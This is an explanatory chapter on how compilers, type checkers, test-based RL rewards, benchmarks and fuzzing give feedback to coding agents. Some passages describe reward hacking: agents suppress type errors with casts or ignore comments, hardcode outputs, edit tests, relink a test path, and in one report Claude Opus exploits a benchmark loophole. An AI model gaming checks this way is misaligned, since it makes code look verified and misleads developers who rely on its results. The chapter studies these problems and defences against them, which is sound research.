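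An agent can use the full text of a compiler's messages. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) gave 16 models 699 programming tasks in C. Whenever a program failed to compile, they returned the code and the error message to the model, allowing up to five attempts. The share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 92.0% to 99.9%.

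The largest gain, Qwen 3 4B's rise from 18.0% to 97.4%, is somewhat misleading because the model's second attempts had almost no text in common with its first. The error probably led the model to produce a proper C program rather than repair individual faults.

On the tasks that benefited most, references to undefined functions fell by 87% and syntax errors by 75%, but programs in the wrong language fell by only 44%. The researchers attribute the difference to the error messages from gcc, the C compiler they used. These messages give the line of a syntax error and name an undefined function, but for Python code gcc produces a confusing series of syntax errors instead of reporting that the code is Python.

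The effect on correctness was smaller. Kjellberg and colleagues checked by hand one solution per model for each of three tasks. With the compiler, wrong solutions fell from 26 to 14 out of 48, but fully correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. The rest were partly correct. Compiler feedback often turned a program that didn't run into one that ran but solved only part of the task.

Agents don't always act on a clear error message. *Opera* (2026) describes an agent working on Proton Mail's web code, where a function had to accept any string. The TypeScript compiler reported two errors. The agent fixed one, then began searching a file of constants, although the compiler was still reporting that a `string` did not fit a parameter of type `MAILBOX_LABEL_IDS`. A second model, acting as a critic, had to direct it back to the remaining error.

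### Blocking type errors as the model writes

A model can also avoid type errors while it is writing. Language models produce text one *token*, or short piece of text, at a time. In *type-constrained decoding*, the program that runs the model blocks any token that can't lead to a well-typed program. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built such a system for a large part of TypeScript. It works as follows:

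1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. The system draws one token from this distribution.
3. A *completion engine* decides whether the program so far, plus this token, could still become a well-typed program.
4. If it could, the system adds the token and returns to step 1. If not, it sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the others and draws again.
5. The system accepts the end marker only when the program is complete and well-typed.

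An ordinary type checker can't do step 3, because it would reject almost any half-written program. The completion engine tracks the declared names and their types, then searches for operations that could turn the current expression into the required type. In one example, CodeLlama 34B had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` was a number but `parseInt` requires a string. Without constraints, the model continued with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. The engine blocked this but allowed `.toString()`, because calling that method on a number gives a string.

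Mündler and colleagues tested six open models on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems. Failed type checks caused 94% of compilation errors, and syntax errors caused 6%. When the models wrote functions from descriptions, type constraints reduced compilation errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Enforcing syntax alone, even perfectly, would have reduced them by only 9.0% and 4.8%. Type constraints increased the median time per problem by 20% to 60%.

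Test results improved much less, by an average of 3.5% relative to the original pass rates. One reason is that stronger models had few compilation errors to remove. Only 17 of Qwen2.5 32B's 636 HumanEval attempts failed to compile, so perfect constraints could have raised its pass rate by at most 2.7 points. The rate rose by 2.2 points, from 79.6% to 81.8%.

Even this gain depends on how the experiment used the constraints. Mündler and colleagues first generated each program without constraints, and generated a new one with constraints only if the first failed to compile. This gave the model a second attempt at the programs that failed, and the constraints couldn't break a program that already compiled.

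Biagiola and colleagues applied the same constraints to every program and got the opposite result. Unconstrained models passed significantly more tests in 22 of 24 combinations of model, benchmark and sampling temperature, with no significant difference in the other two. At the lowest temperature, Qwen2.5 32B passed 82.3% of HumanEval without constraints and 72.3% with them.

The completion engine rejected some valid programs. TypeScript lets a function call another that appears later in the file, but the engine doesn't support this. In one HumanEval task, a model would have called `isPalindrome` before defining it. After the letters `is`, the engine allowed only names that already existed, so the model wrote `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program passed type checking but gave wrong answers. Of 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints,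 the engine would have rejected 982.

Biagiola and colleagues also tested constraints on TOML, a simple language for configuration files, where they could build a checker that accepted every valid file. Constraints improved results there by 2.5% to 54%, with the largest gain for a small model. This suggests that constraints help when the checker covers the whole language or when they are used as a fallback, as in Mündler and colleagues' experiment. The type rules in *ChopChop* (2025), a later system, keep every program that might be well-typed, at the risk of letting through some that are not.

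### Do stricter languages help agents?

If type errors are good feedback, we might expect agents to write more correct code in languages with strict type checks. Developers seem to be moving towards these languages. According to GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025), TypeScript became the most used language on the site in August 2025, and AI may have contributed. But its popularity doesn't show that types make agents' code more correct.

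*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) provides some weak evidence from one company's repository. When the company used Anthropic's Opus, 41.7% of commits (saved changes) to mainly TypeScript code were fixes, compared with 48.4% for Python. After it switched to GLM, an open-weight model, the shares rose to 63.3% for TypeScript and 86.8% for Python. The researchers suggest that the TypeScript compiler caught more of GLM's errors before they reached a commit. But neither gap between the languages was statistically significant, and the code in the two languages may have done different jobs.

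An experiment from March 2026 seemed to favour dynamic languages. Endoh, in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, had the coding agent Claude Code write a small version of Git, the version control system, 20 times in each of 15 setups. Ruby, Python and JavaScript were the fastest and cheapest. The most useful comparison is between plain Python and Python with mypy on its strict setting, because the language is the same:

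| Setup | Average time | Average cost | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 74.6 s | $0.38 | 235 |
| Python with strict mypy | 125.3 s | $0.57 | 326 |
| TypeScript | 133.0 s | $0.62 | 310 |
| Rust | 113.7 s | $0.54 | 303 |

Strict checking made the work take about 1.7 times as long. The experiment couldn't show whether it improved the code, because both Python setups passed every test. Endoh, who helps develop Ruby, reported only three failures in 600 runs, two in Rust and one in Haskell, and suggested that such languages might be harder for AI.

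Dan Luu's blog post *pl tokens* showed that the Rust failures came from a mistake in the experiment. One test looked for the program in the wrong place. The first Go agent made the test pass by linking that location to its own program, so every later run used the Go program for that test. The Rust runs failed because they came before Go. When Luu tested the Rust programs properly, all of them passed. Luu also found that many programs passed the tests even though they left out large parts of the specification.

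Luu then gave GPT-5.6 Sol two larger tasks in many languages: writing a decoder for the zstd compression format and reimplementing the document converter Pandoc. On zstd, dynamic languages did better than static ones at medium reasoning effort, but neither group had a clear advantage at the highest effort. The Pandoc results showed no strong pattern either. Popular languages did somewhat better on both tasks, while obscure ones tended to do poorly. Luu warns that these were quick tests and probably contain mistakes.

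Models probably do better in popular languages because their training data contains more code in them. Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2025) also attribute models' difficulties with Prolog and Lisp to a shortage of public code in *From Reasoning to Code*. A strict compiler for an unfamiliar language may therefore report more errors simply because the model makes more.

But training data can't be the whole explanation. In *Why Elixir is the best language for AI* (2026), Valim, the creator of Elixir, cites a Tencent study in which models completed more tasks in Elixir than in any of 19 other languages, although Elixir is much less popular than Python. In two informal trials by Endoh, however, Elixir took roughly two and five times as long as Ruby. These results are inconsistent, so there is no good evidence that stricter languages generally lead agents to write more correct programs.

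### Well-typed programs can be wrong

Types usually describe only a small part of what a program must do. If the interval function used `<` instead of `<=`, it would fail to merge touching intervals, but its types would be the same. A function that always returned an empty list would also match the annotations. Some languages have types precise enough to require that the output be sorted and free of overlaps, which is a step towards formal verification. Without such types, code can compile cleanly and still contain many faults. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 89.75% of the best model's patches compiled at the final comparison, but only 53.0% both compiled and made the right repair.

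An agent can also silence the checker. Most type systems have *escape hatches*, ways for programmers to turn off checking where the rules are too restrictive. In the faulty interval function, an agent could declare `merged` as `list[Any]`, where `Any` turns off checking for the list's contents. It could also add the comment `# type: ignore` to line 8, or use a cast, `cast(list[float], (start, end))`, which tells mypy to treat the tuple as a list without converting it. Each of these removes the error message, but the function still crashes when two intervals overlap. TypeScript's equivalents are the type `any`, comments such as `@ts-ignore`, and casts with the keyword `as`.

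Silencing an error isn't always wrong. In an example from *Mid-Harness* (2026), a TypeScript error prevented a test suite from running, and the agent wasn't allowed to edit the test files. A model that compared possible fixes preferred a setting that made the test tool ignore that error code. This may have been the only practical solution, but it would hide later errors of that kind.

*AgenticTyper* (2026) uses escape hatches more carefully. Its agents add types to old JavaScript projects and insert a `@ts-expect-error` comment when they can't remove an error without changing what the program does. They mark likely bugs for a person to review. After each edit, the system compares the resulting JavaScript with the original, since adding types alone shouldn't change it.

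People also use escape hatches such as `any`, which *To Type or Not to Type?* (2022) found about once per 100 lines on average in 305 TypeScript projects. Projects that used `any` more had slightly more code smells (correlation 0.26), which are patterns that suggest poor design, but not a higher share of bug-fixing commits. A tool can easily count uses of `any`, casts and comments that suppress type errors, so developers can forbid them or penalise them in training. This wouldn't stop a model from choosing types that are accurate but too broad to be useful.

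### The part of style that types improve

Type annotations do improve one part of style, the description of a function's interface. The first line of the annotated version A shows that the function takes and returns lists of lists of numbers. A comment could give the same information, but it might become outdated when the code changes, whereas the type checker reports many mismatches between annotations and code.

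A type checker can test the annotations a model adds to existing code. In *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025), a model annotates a program and the system accepts the result if mypy finds no errors. Mypy can catch an annotation that contradicts the code, but it would also accept a program annotated with `Any` throughout.

Version B passes the same check as version A. Its first line becomes:

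```python
def process(data: list[list[float]]) -> list[list[float]]:
```

The lists `res` and `res2` also need annotations, like `merged` in version A, because mypy can't infer what these empty lists will contain. With those additions, both versions pass even in mypy's strict mode. Version B is now a little clearer, since its first line describes the data, which the names `process` and `data` don't. But mypy doesn't report those names, the unused variable `count`, the redundant loop or the catch-all exception handler. Some compilers would catch one of these faults. Valim notes that Elixir's looks for unused variables, so it would warn about one like `count`.

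## Automated tests as reward and as feedback

A compiler accepts a function that merges intervals wrongly, as long as its types match. A test suite runs the function and compares its output with the right answer, so it measures functional correctness much more directly. Test results have become the standard reward for training models to write code, and agents also use them to find and fix mistakes.

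### From test results to a reward

To train a model on test results, developers need a large collection of programming problems that come with tests. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CODERL+*, used 27,000 problems, mostly from programming contests. For each problem the model wrote eight programs, and each program earned a reward:

reward = 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0

A program that passes 19 tests out of 20 earns nothing. GRPO, the training method from the previous section, then turns each reward *r* into an advantage *A*:

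A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose five of the eight attempts at writing the interval function pass. The mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.775, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.291. Training then makes every token of a passing attempt more likely and every token of a failing attempt less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

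The size of the push depends on how many attempts pass:

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none pass | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.646 | −0.378 |
| 5 of 8 | +0.775 | −1.291 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.378 | −2.646 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none fail |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. The model learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, so a problem is useful only while the model solves it some of the time.

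### Why versions A and B earn the same

If versions A and B of the interval function are both among the five passing attempts, each gets an advantage of +0.775, so this reward does not favour the cleaner program. In version B, the tokens of the redundant second loop and the catch-all exception handler get the same advantage as the tokens of the code that merges the intervals.

Giving equal rewards to all passing programs tends to strengthen whatever habits the model already has, provided that the code works. If four of the five passing programs look like version B and one looks like version A, training pushes the model towards B's style four times and towards A's once. Once all eight attempts pass, the signal disappears, even if all eight are as clumsy as version B.

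GRPO does treat long and short attempts differently in one way, because its usual formula averages the update over an attempt's tokens. A short passing attempt is therefore reinforced more per token than a long one, which slightly favours version A. But the averaging also weakens the penalty per token on a long failing attempt. Kadam cites research that found this bias makes responses longer, especially wrong ones. An attempt also includes the reasoning the model writes before the program, and Kadam knows of no direct measurement of whether longer reasoning leads to longer code.

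### From CodeRL to DeepSeek-R1

Researchers used test results as a reward years before the method became standard. CodeRL (2022) gave graded penalties to programs that failed and trained a second model, the critic, to help judge the first model's attempts. RLEF (2024) extended training over several turns. The model wrote a program, received the results of running it and tried again, so it learned to use feedback as well as to write code. According to Masud and colleagues, both systems base their reward on functional correctness and differ mainly in how they optimise the model.

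Jiang and colleagues judge that the early systems improved models too little to displace supervised training, in which a model imitates good solutions. In their view, this changed with DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It combined GRPO with long written reasoning before each answer. GRPO also takes less computation than PPO, an older and widely used method, because it compares attempts with one another instead of using a separate model to estimate their value.

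### How much test rewards raise correctness

Some of the largest published gains come from models that had been through pre-training only. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CODESCALER*, trained two such models with GRPO on three collections of problems. DeepCoder has 24,000 problems with verified tests. KodCode and rStarCoder are larger, but their tests were generated automatically. The table gives the average share of correct programs, in per cent, over four benchmarks:

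| Model | Before training | DeepCoder | KodCode | rStarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.0 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 31.8 | 39.1 | 37.7 | 38.4 |

On problems from the contest site Codeforces, the smaller model's score rose from 5.4% to 16.4%. Some of these gains may come from learning to present a complete program, since Zhu and colleagues noticed that models sometimes gave only fragments early in training. Both models did best with the smallest collection, so test quality seems to have mattered more than the number of problems.

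Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained less. When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, its score rose from 50.6% to 60.0% on LeetCode problems but only from 34.3% to 35.4% on LiveCodeBench, and it fell from 88.4% to 87.2% on HumanEval. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the same model on other problems, its HumanEval score rose to 91.5%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the model solved two fewer in the first experiment and five more in the second, which is weak evidence about the method.

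The gains also vary between models. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, the test reward left Seed-Coder's HumanEval score unchanged and lowered the scores of two diffusion models, which write code by refining a whole draft at once. Training Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder also took nearly twice as long as with a reward that only analysed the source code, because the programs had to be run.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a bare pass or fail teaches a model too little about what its code does. After ordinary GRPO, their model was only slightly better at working out variables' values in a running program. Their method, CodeRL+, also trains the model to predict the final value of each variable in programs that failed during training, which a computer can check by running the program. With CodeRL+, the Qwen model reached 63.3% on LeetCode and 90.9% on HumanEval. The effect was larger for Llama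 3.1 8B, whose average over three benchmarks stayed at 30.9% with ordinary GRPO and rose to 42.1% with CodeRL+.

Zhu and colleagues instead used test verdicts to train a reward model, which estimates from a program's code, without running it, how likely the program is to be correct. These scores worked better as a reward than the tests did, raising the larger model's average to 43.4%. Two earlier reward models had done worse than the tests. A graded score can separate programs that all pass or all fail, but this reward model was trained to predict correctness and has no built-in tendency to score version A higher.

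### Repairing code after a failed test

Training reduces a test run to a single number. In an agent loop, the model reads the full output. Suppose an agent has written version A with `<` instead of `<=`, and the project contains this test:

```python
def test_touching_intervals():
    result = merge_intervals([[1, 3], [3, 5]])
    assert result == [[1, 5]]
```

The testing framework pytest reports:

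```text
>       assert result == [[1, 5]]
E       assert [[1, 3], [3, 5]] == [[1, 5]]
E         At index 0 diff: [1, 3] != [1, 5]
E         Left contains one more item: [3, 5]
```

The message shows the actual and expected output, but it doesn't point to the faulty comparison the way a type checker points to a faulty line, so the agent has to infer the cause. It might change `<` to `<=`, or it might leave the first loop alone and add a second one that merges touching intervals. Both repairs pass the test, and the second produces code very similar to version B.

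Such a repair helps only with the current task, and the model may make the same mistake on the next one. Training can teach the model to avoid the mistake on new problems, but it takes a great many attempts.

An agent also gets feedback only from the tests it can run. SWE-bench, for example, hides the tests that will grade the patch, so the agent can only run the project's existing tests or write new ones. If it has misunderstood the issue, it may write tests that check for the wrong behavior, and its incorrect code will pass them.

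### Tests that miss wrong code

Suppose the only test of the interval function is that `[[1, 3], [2, 6], [8, 10]]` becomes `[[1, 6], [8, 10]]`. Version A would still pass after any of these changes:

- Leaving out `sorted`, because the input is already in order.
- Replacing `<=` with `<`, because no two intervals merely touch.
- Replacing `max(merged[-1][1], end)` with `end`, because no interval lies inside another.

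A version with all three faults would pass too.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how often HumanEval's tests miss such faults. Their system, EvalPlus, generated new inputs automatically and took the expected outputs from corrected reference solutions, raising the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, because for 20 of the 164 problems it had written a wrong program that passed the original tests. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests also overtook it on the new ones.

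One of the wrong programs was supposed to return the elements common to two lists, in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The elements still came out in order on HumanEval's few small inputs.

Liu and colleagues also found 18 defects in the reference solutions, affecting about 11% of the problems. In a function that checks dates, a missing pair of brackets made the reference solution reject the 31st of every month, and none of the original tests revealed the error.

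Most of the 764 tests were redundant. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on a subset of about 16 tests per problem, chosen to catch the same faults, which was close to its score on the full set.

Weak tests also lower the quality of training data. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, had one model write problems, solutions and tests, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 solutions that passed. When the test-writing model was given a candidate solution and targeted edge cases, the trained model scored about three percentage points higher than when the test-writing model was given only the problem. Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one also added about three points, but requiring three or four made the results worse. The stricter filters removed more of the hard problems. They also removed good but unconventional solutions that failed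 faulty tests, which narrowed the range of styles in the training data.

Gureja and colleagues recovered some of this loss by keeping solutions that passed most of the tests, but this worked only when the tests were demanding. Zhu and colleagues' reward model, however, got worse when they counted programs that passed 80% of the tests as correct. The reliability of the tests probably explains the difference. Zhu and colleagues used verified tests, so a failure usually meant that the program was wrong, whereas a failure on one of Gureja and colleagues' generated tests often meant that the test was wrong.

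### Tests that reject working code

This second problem is more serious in benchmarks built from real projects. SWE-bench grades a patch with two sets of tests from the original project: tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and regression tests, which check that everything else still works. The project's developers wrote the first set for one particular fix, so a different fix can work and still fail those tests.

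For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers examined the 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the issue never mentioned. For one problem, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that solved the problem with a differently named function failed at the import. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't describe. For one problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the original patch had fixed three issues, and the tests covered all three although the task described only one.

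Strict tests of this kind check an element of style, the function's name, as well as behaviour. But they only check whether the name matches the original author's, so even a better name would fail.

The audit found about 82 flawed problems, 16% of the benchmark, which OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Yet the leading system's 97% score leaves only 15 problems unsolved, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones, and memory is a likely reason. One task required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task didn't mention. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the web framework Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

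OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Over eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers counted 249 in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that incomplete patches passed. Some prompts were misleading or left out requirements.

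Careful test writing can avoid most of these errors. The company Datacurve built DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original tasks with hand-written graders, which, as Epoch AI explains, check observable behaviour and don't require a specific implementation. Datacurve compared it with SWE-bench Pro by drawing 30 tasks from each, collecting three attempts per task from each of ten model configurations, and asking a language model whether each patch really solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* gives the results:

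| Benchmark | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Datacurve was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and the language model it used as the standard can also make mistakes. In an independent check, *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each task's reference solution through that task's grader, which took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. Four of the 113 solutions failed. Kim could not tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unreliable or the software environment had changed since Datacurve built it. Even if all four tasks are broken, that is under 4% of the benchmark, compared with about 30% for SWE-bench Pro.

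Similar flaws in training problems would distort the reward. In the group of eight attempts, a correct program that a strict test rejects gets −1.291, and a wrong program that a weak test accepts gets +0.775. If the tests require a function name that the problem never mentions, every attempt in most groups will fail, and the model will learn nothing from those groups. When only one attempt in a group happens to use the right name, it gets +2.646.

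### Why repeated attempts reach a ceiling

If a model's first program fails, a developer can keep asking for another until one passes. This would eventually solve any problem that the model has some chance of solving if the tests were perfect, but *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) explains that imperfect tests remove this guarantee.

Let *c* be the chance that an attempt is correct and *w* the chance that it is wrong but passes the tests. The process stops at the first program that passes, so the chance that this program is correct is

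c / (c + w)

Suppose *c* is 30% and *w* is 10%. One attempt gives a correct program 30% of the time. Allowing up to five attempts raises this to 69%, but even unlimited attempts can't raise it above 75%. A model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt will therefore always be ahead. Only a better model or better tests can raise the 75% limit, because more attempts don't change the ratio of *c* to *w*.

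Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, using the original tests to select programs and the EvalPlus tests to judge them. The weaker a model was, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Several weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

Extra attempts can also do harm. A model solves the easy problems within a few tries, so the later attempts all go to hard problems, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that experiment, even if computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, it was better not to use the model at all.

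These models are now old, and some of the errors are debatable because HumanEval often leaves edge cases unclear. For example, one program was counted as wrong because it raised an error when given an empty list instead of returning an empty list. But the argument applies to any model and any imperfect tests, and there is some similar, newer evidence. When Kadam drew more samples from two of Google's Gemma models and kept the highest-ranked sample, fewer of the chosen programs passed the hidden tests. Kadam's ranking also counted warnings from static analysis, so weak tests may not be the only cause.

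Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow simple style rules about naming, comments and length. The wrong programs that passed HumanEval's tests broke these rules more often than the correct ones did. Better tests may therefore also remove some badly written code, but they would still accept version B because it is correct.

### Gaming the tests

Some wrong programs pass because the tests miss an honest mistake, and others pass because the model exploits the tests. A model can write the expected outputs into its program, edit or delete a failing test, or change the code that compares the results. METR's reviewers found functional faults in many patches that had passed, but such faults can occur without the model exploiting the tests.

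Reinforcement learning can encourage a model to game the tests, because the reward is the same however a program passes. If seven honest attempts at a hard problem fail and the eighth passes by returning a memorised answer, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.646. Faulty problems make gaming more likely, because when the tests reject every reasonable solution, only a lucky guess, a remembered solution or a trick can earn the reward.

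Even leading models sometimes take shortcuts. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve's work on DeepSWE revealed that Claude Opus was exploiting a loophole in a benchmark.

Developers can make tests harder to game by preventing an agent from editing the test files, cutting off its internet access (as DeepSWE does), and grading its work with hidden tests.

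## Fuzzing and property-based testing

A hand-written test covers one input, and someone has to work out the right output for it. Property-based testing and fuzzing generate inputs automatically, so a few lines of code can test thousands of them. EvalPlus used generated inputs to expose wrong programs on HumanEval. Generating inputs is easier than providing an oracle, which decides whether each output is correct, because nobody has worked out the right answers in advance.

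### Properties of the interval function

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a Haskell tool of the same name that made property-based testing popular. The programmer writes a *property*, a statement that should be true for every valid input, as an ordinary function. The tool checks it on many random inputs.

Hypothesis is a similar tool for Python. A Hypothesis test needs a *generator*, which produces valid inputs, and assertions that check the properties. This one states four properties of the interval function:

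```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

# Two whole numbers from 0 to 20, smaller one first
interval = st.tuples(st.integers(0, 20), st.integers(0, 20)).map(sorted)

def covers(intervals, point):
    return any(start <= point <= end for start, end in intervals)

@given(st.lists(interval))
def test_merge_intervals(intervals):
    result = merge_intervals(intervals)

    # 1. Sorted and disjoint
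    assert all(start <= end for start, end in result)
    assert all(a[1] < b[0] for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))

    # 2. Same points covered
    for i in range(41):
        assert covers(result, i / 2) == covers(intervals, i / 2)

    # 3. Unchanged when applied twice
    assert merge_intervals(result) == result

    # 4. Unaffected by input order
    assert merge_intervals(intervals[::-1]) == result
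```

The generator sorts each pair because the specification doesn't cover inputs such as `[6, 2]`, so a failure on one would be a false alarm. The second check uses steps of 0.5 because `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]` and `[[1, 4]]` cover the same whole numbers.

Most properties are weak on their own. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies all of these except the second, and a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies the second and third. But the first two together allow only one output for each input, so they specify the function completely. The other two follow from them but are still useful because they are easy to write, and you can write the fourth without knowing what merging means.

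When a test fails, Hypothesis *shrinks* the input. It tries shorter lists and smaller numbers, and keeps each change that still makes the test fail. In the previous section, three different faults in version A passed a hand-written test. Each of them breaks a property on a very small input:

| Fault in version A | Small failing input | Output | Property broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No `sorted` | `[[1, 1], [0, 0]]` | `[[1, 1]]` | Same points covered |
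| `<` instead of `<=` | `[[0, 0], [0, 0]]` | `[[0, 0], [0, 0]]` | Sorted and disjoint |
| `end` instead of `max(...)` | `[[0, 2], [1, 1]]` | `[[0, 1]]` | Same points covered |

### How many inputs are enough?

Suppose a bug appears on a fraction *p* of the inputs that a generator produces. One random input misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of catching the bug is therefore

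1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For a bug that appears on one input in a thousand, this gives:

| Number of inputs | Chance of catching the bug |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 100 (the default in Hypothesis) | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The first row is unfair to human testers, who choose edge cases on purpose. The formula also doesn't show how much *p* depends on the generator. Suppose a generator draws two intervals, with endpoints chosen uniformly from the whole numbers 0 to 20. One interval ends where the other starts about 6% of the time, so about 70 inputs give a 99% chance of catching `<` in place of `<=`. If the endpoints could be any of a million numbers, the same chance would take about 3.5 million inputs.

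### How a fuzzer finds new inputs

Fuzzing began as a way to find crashes and security holes, and it usually works on raw bytes. To fuzz a library, someone must first write a *harness*, a small program that turns the bytes into calls to the library's functions. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, describe the standard method, coverage-guided fuzzing. In outline, the fuzzer repeats these steps:

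1. Pick an input from a collection, which starts with a few samples.
2. Mutate it, for example by changing a byte, deleting a piece or splicing in part of another input.
3. Run the program on the result and record which branches of the code it executes.
4. If the input reached a new branch, add it to the collection.
5. If the oracle reports a failure, save the input for a person or an agent to examine.

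Step 4 makes rare bugs much easier to reach. Suppose a bug appears only when a file begins with four particular bytes. A fuzzer that generates random files would need about four billion attempts on average to find it. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte opens a new branch, and the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. The fuzzer then needs about 256 mutations at the right position for each byte, or roughly a thousand in all.

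The simplest oracle is a crash. Fuzzers usually add *sanitizers*, extra checks that stop the program when it makes a memory error, such as reading past the end of an array. This oracle works on any program and requires no specification, which helps explain why Google's OSS-Fuzz service has reported more than 50,000 bugs in open-source software. But a crash oracle can't detect a wrong answer. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) found that 81.1% of 1,068 OSS-Fuzz harnesses didn't check what the program computed.

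If version A used `<` by mistake, it would never crash on a valid input, so this kind of fuzzing would miss the bug. On malformed inputs, checking only for crashes even favours the worse style, because a fuzzer would report version A's errors but not those that version B's catch-all handler hides.

A fuzzer can also check stated properties, like those in the Hypothesis test, or compare the program's output with a reference program's. Version B could serve as the reference for testing a new version of the interval function, since a reference only has to be correct. The reference for a fast, complicated algorithm is often a slow, simple one. As *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out, comparing against a reference assumes that the reference meets the requirement and that the test ignores incidental behaviour. If a new interval function returned tuples where version B returns lists, a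 strict comparison would fail on almost every input.

### Models that write the tests

Property-based testing has never been as common as ordinary testing, partly because good properties are hard to think of. Language models could remove this obstacle, but *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, summarises an early experiment from 2023 in which models often wrote trivial or false properties.

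Agents do better because they can run their tests and reconsider the failures. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, write Hypothesis tests and report likely bugs. In one case, the agent tested whether a dictionary could be reassembled after a function split it into chunks. The test failed because the function kept returning the first chunk. The agent produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 of the more promising ones and judged 28 to be real bugs, or about $10 per real bug.

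Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, gave the same agent a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and harder targets. These were ten large programs, including PyTorch, PostgreSQL and the compilers GCC and Clang. For a tool that lists when scheduled jobs will run, the agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the rules in the manual and compared the tool's output with the model's. The tool wrongly listed a Monday for a job that should run every second day from Sunday. Maintainers have confirmed 109 of the 180 bugs that the researchers reported, 65 of which nobody else had reported. Of the 180, 24 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs, and the other 156 were wrong results, which a crash oracle would have missed.

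Models also write fuzzing harnesses. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of agents that prepares, runs and revises a whole fuzzing campaign. In tests on 20 C and C++ libraries, it found 102 new bugs at a cost of about $3 per library. The main difficulty is that a faulty harness can crash a sound library. In one example, a harness for a video library chose between two image formats but always allocated memory for the smaller one. The library then read past the end of the image, and the crash report pointed to code deep inside the library.

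The false alarm rates in these studies depend heavily on how much checking came first:

| Study | Cases examined | Real bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naziri and colleagues | 30 test failures, before review | 9 | 21 (70%) |
| Maaz and colleagues | 50 reports by the agent | 28 | 22 (44%) |
| Lyu and colleagues | 128 crashes that agents blamed on a library | 102 | 26 (20%) |
| Sheng and colleagues | 42 reports sent to maintainers | 29 so far | 2 (5%) |
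| Naziri and colleagues | 180 reports sent to maintainers | 109 so far | 3 (2%) |

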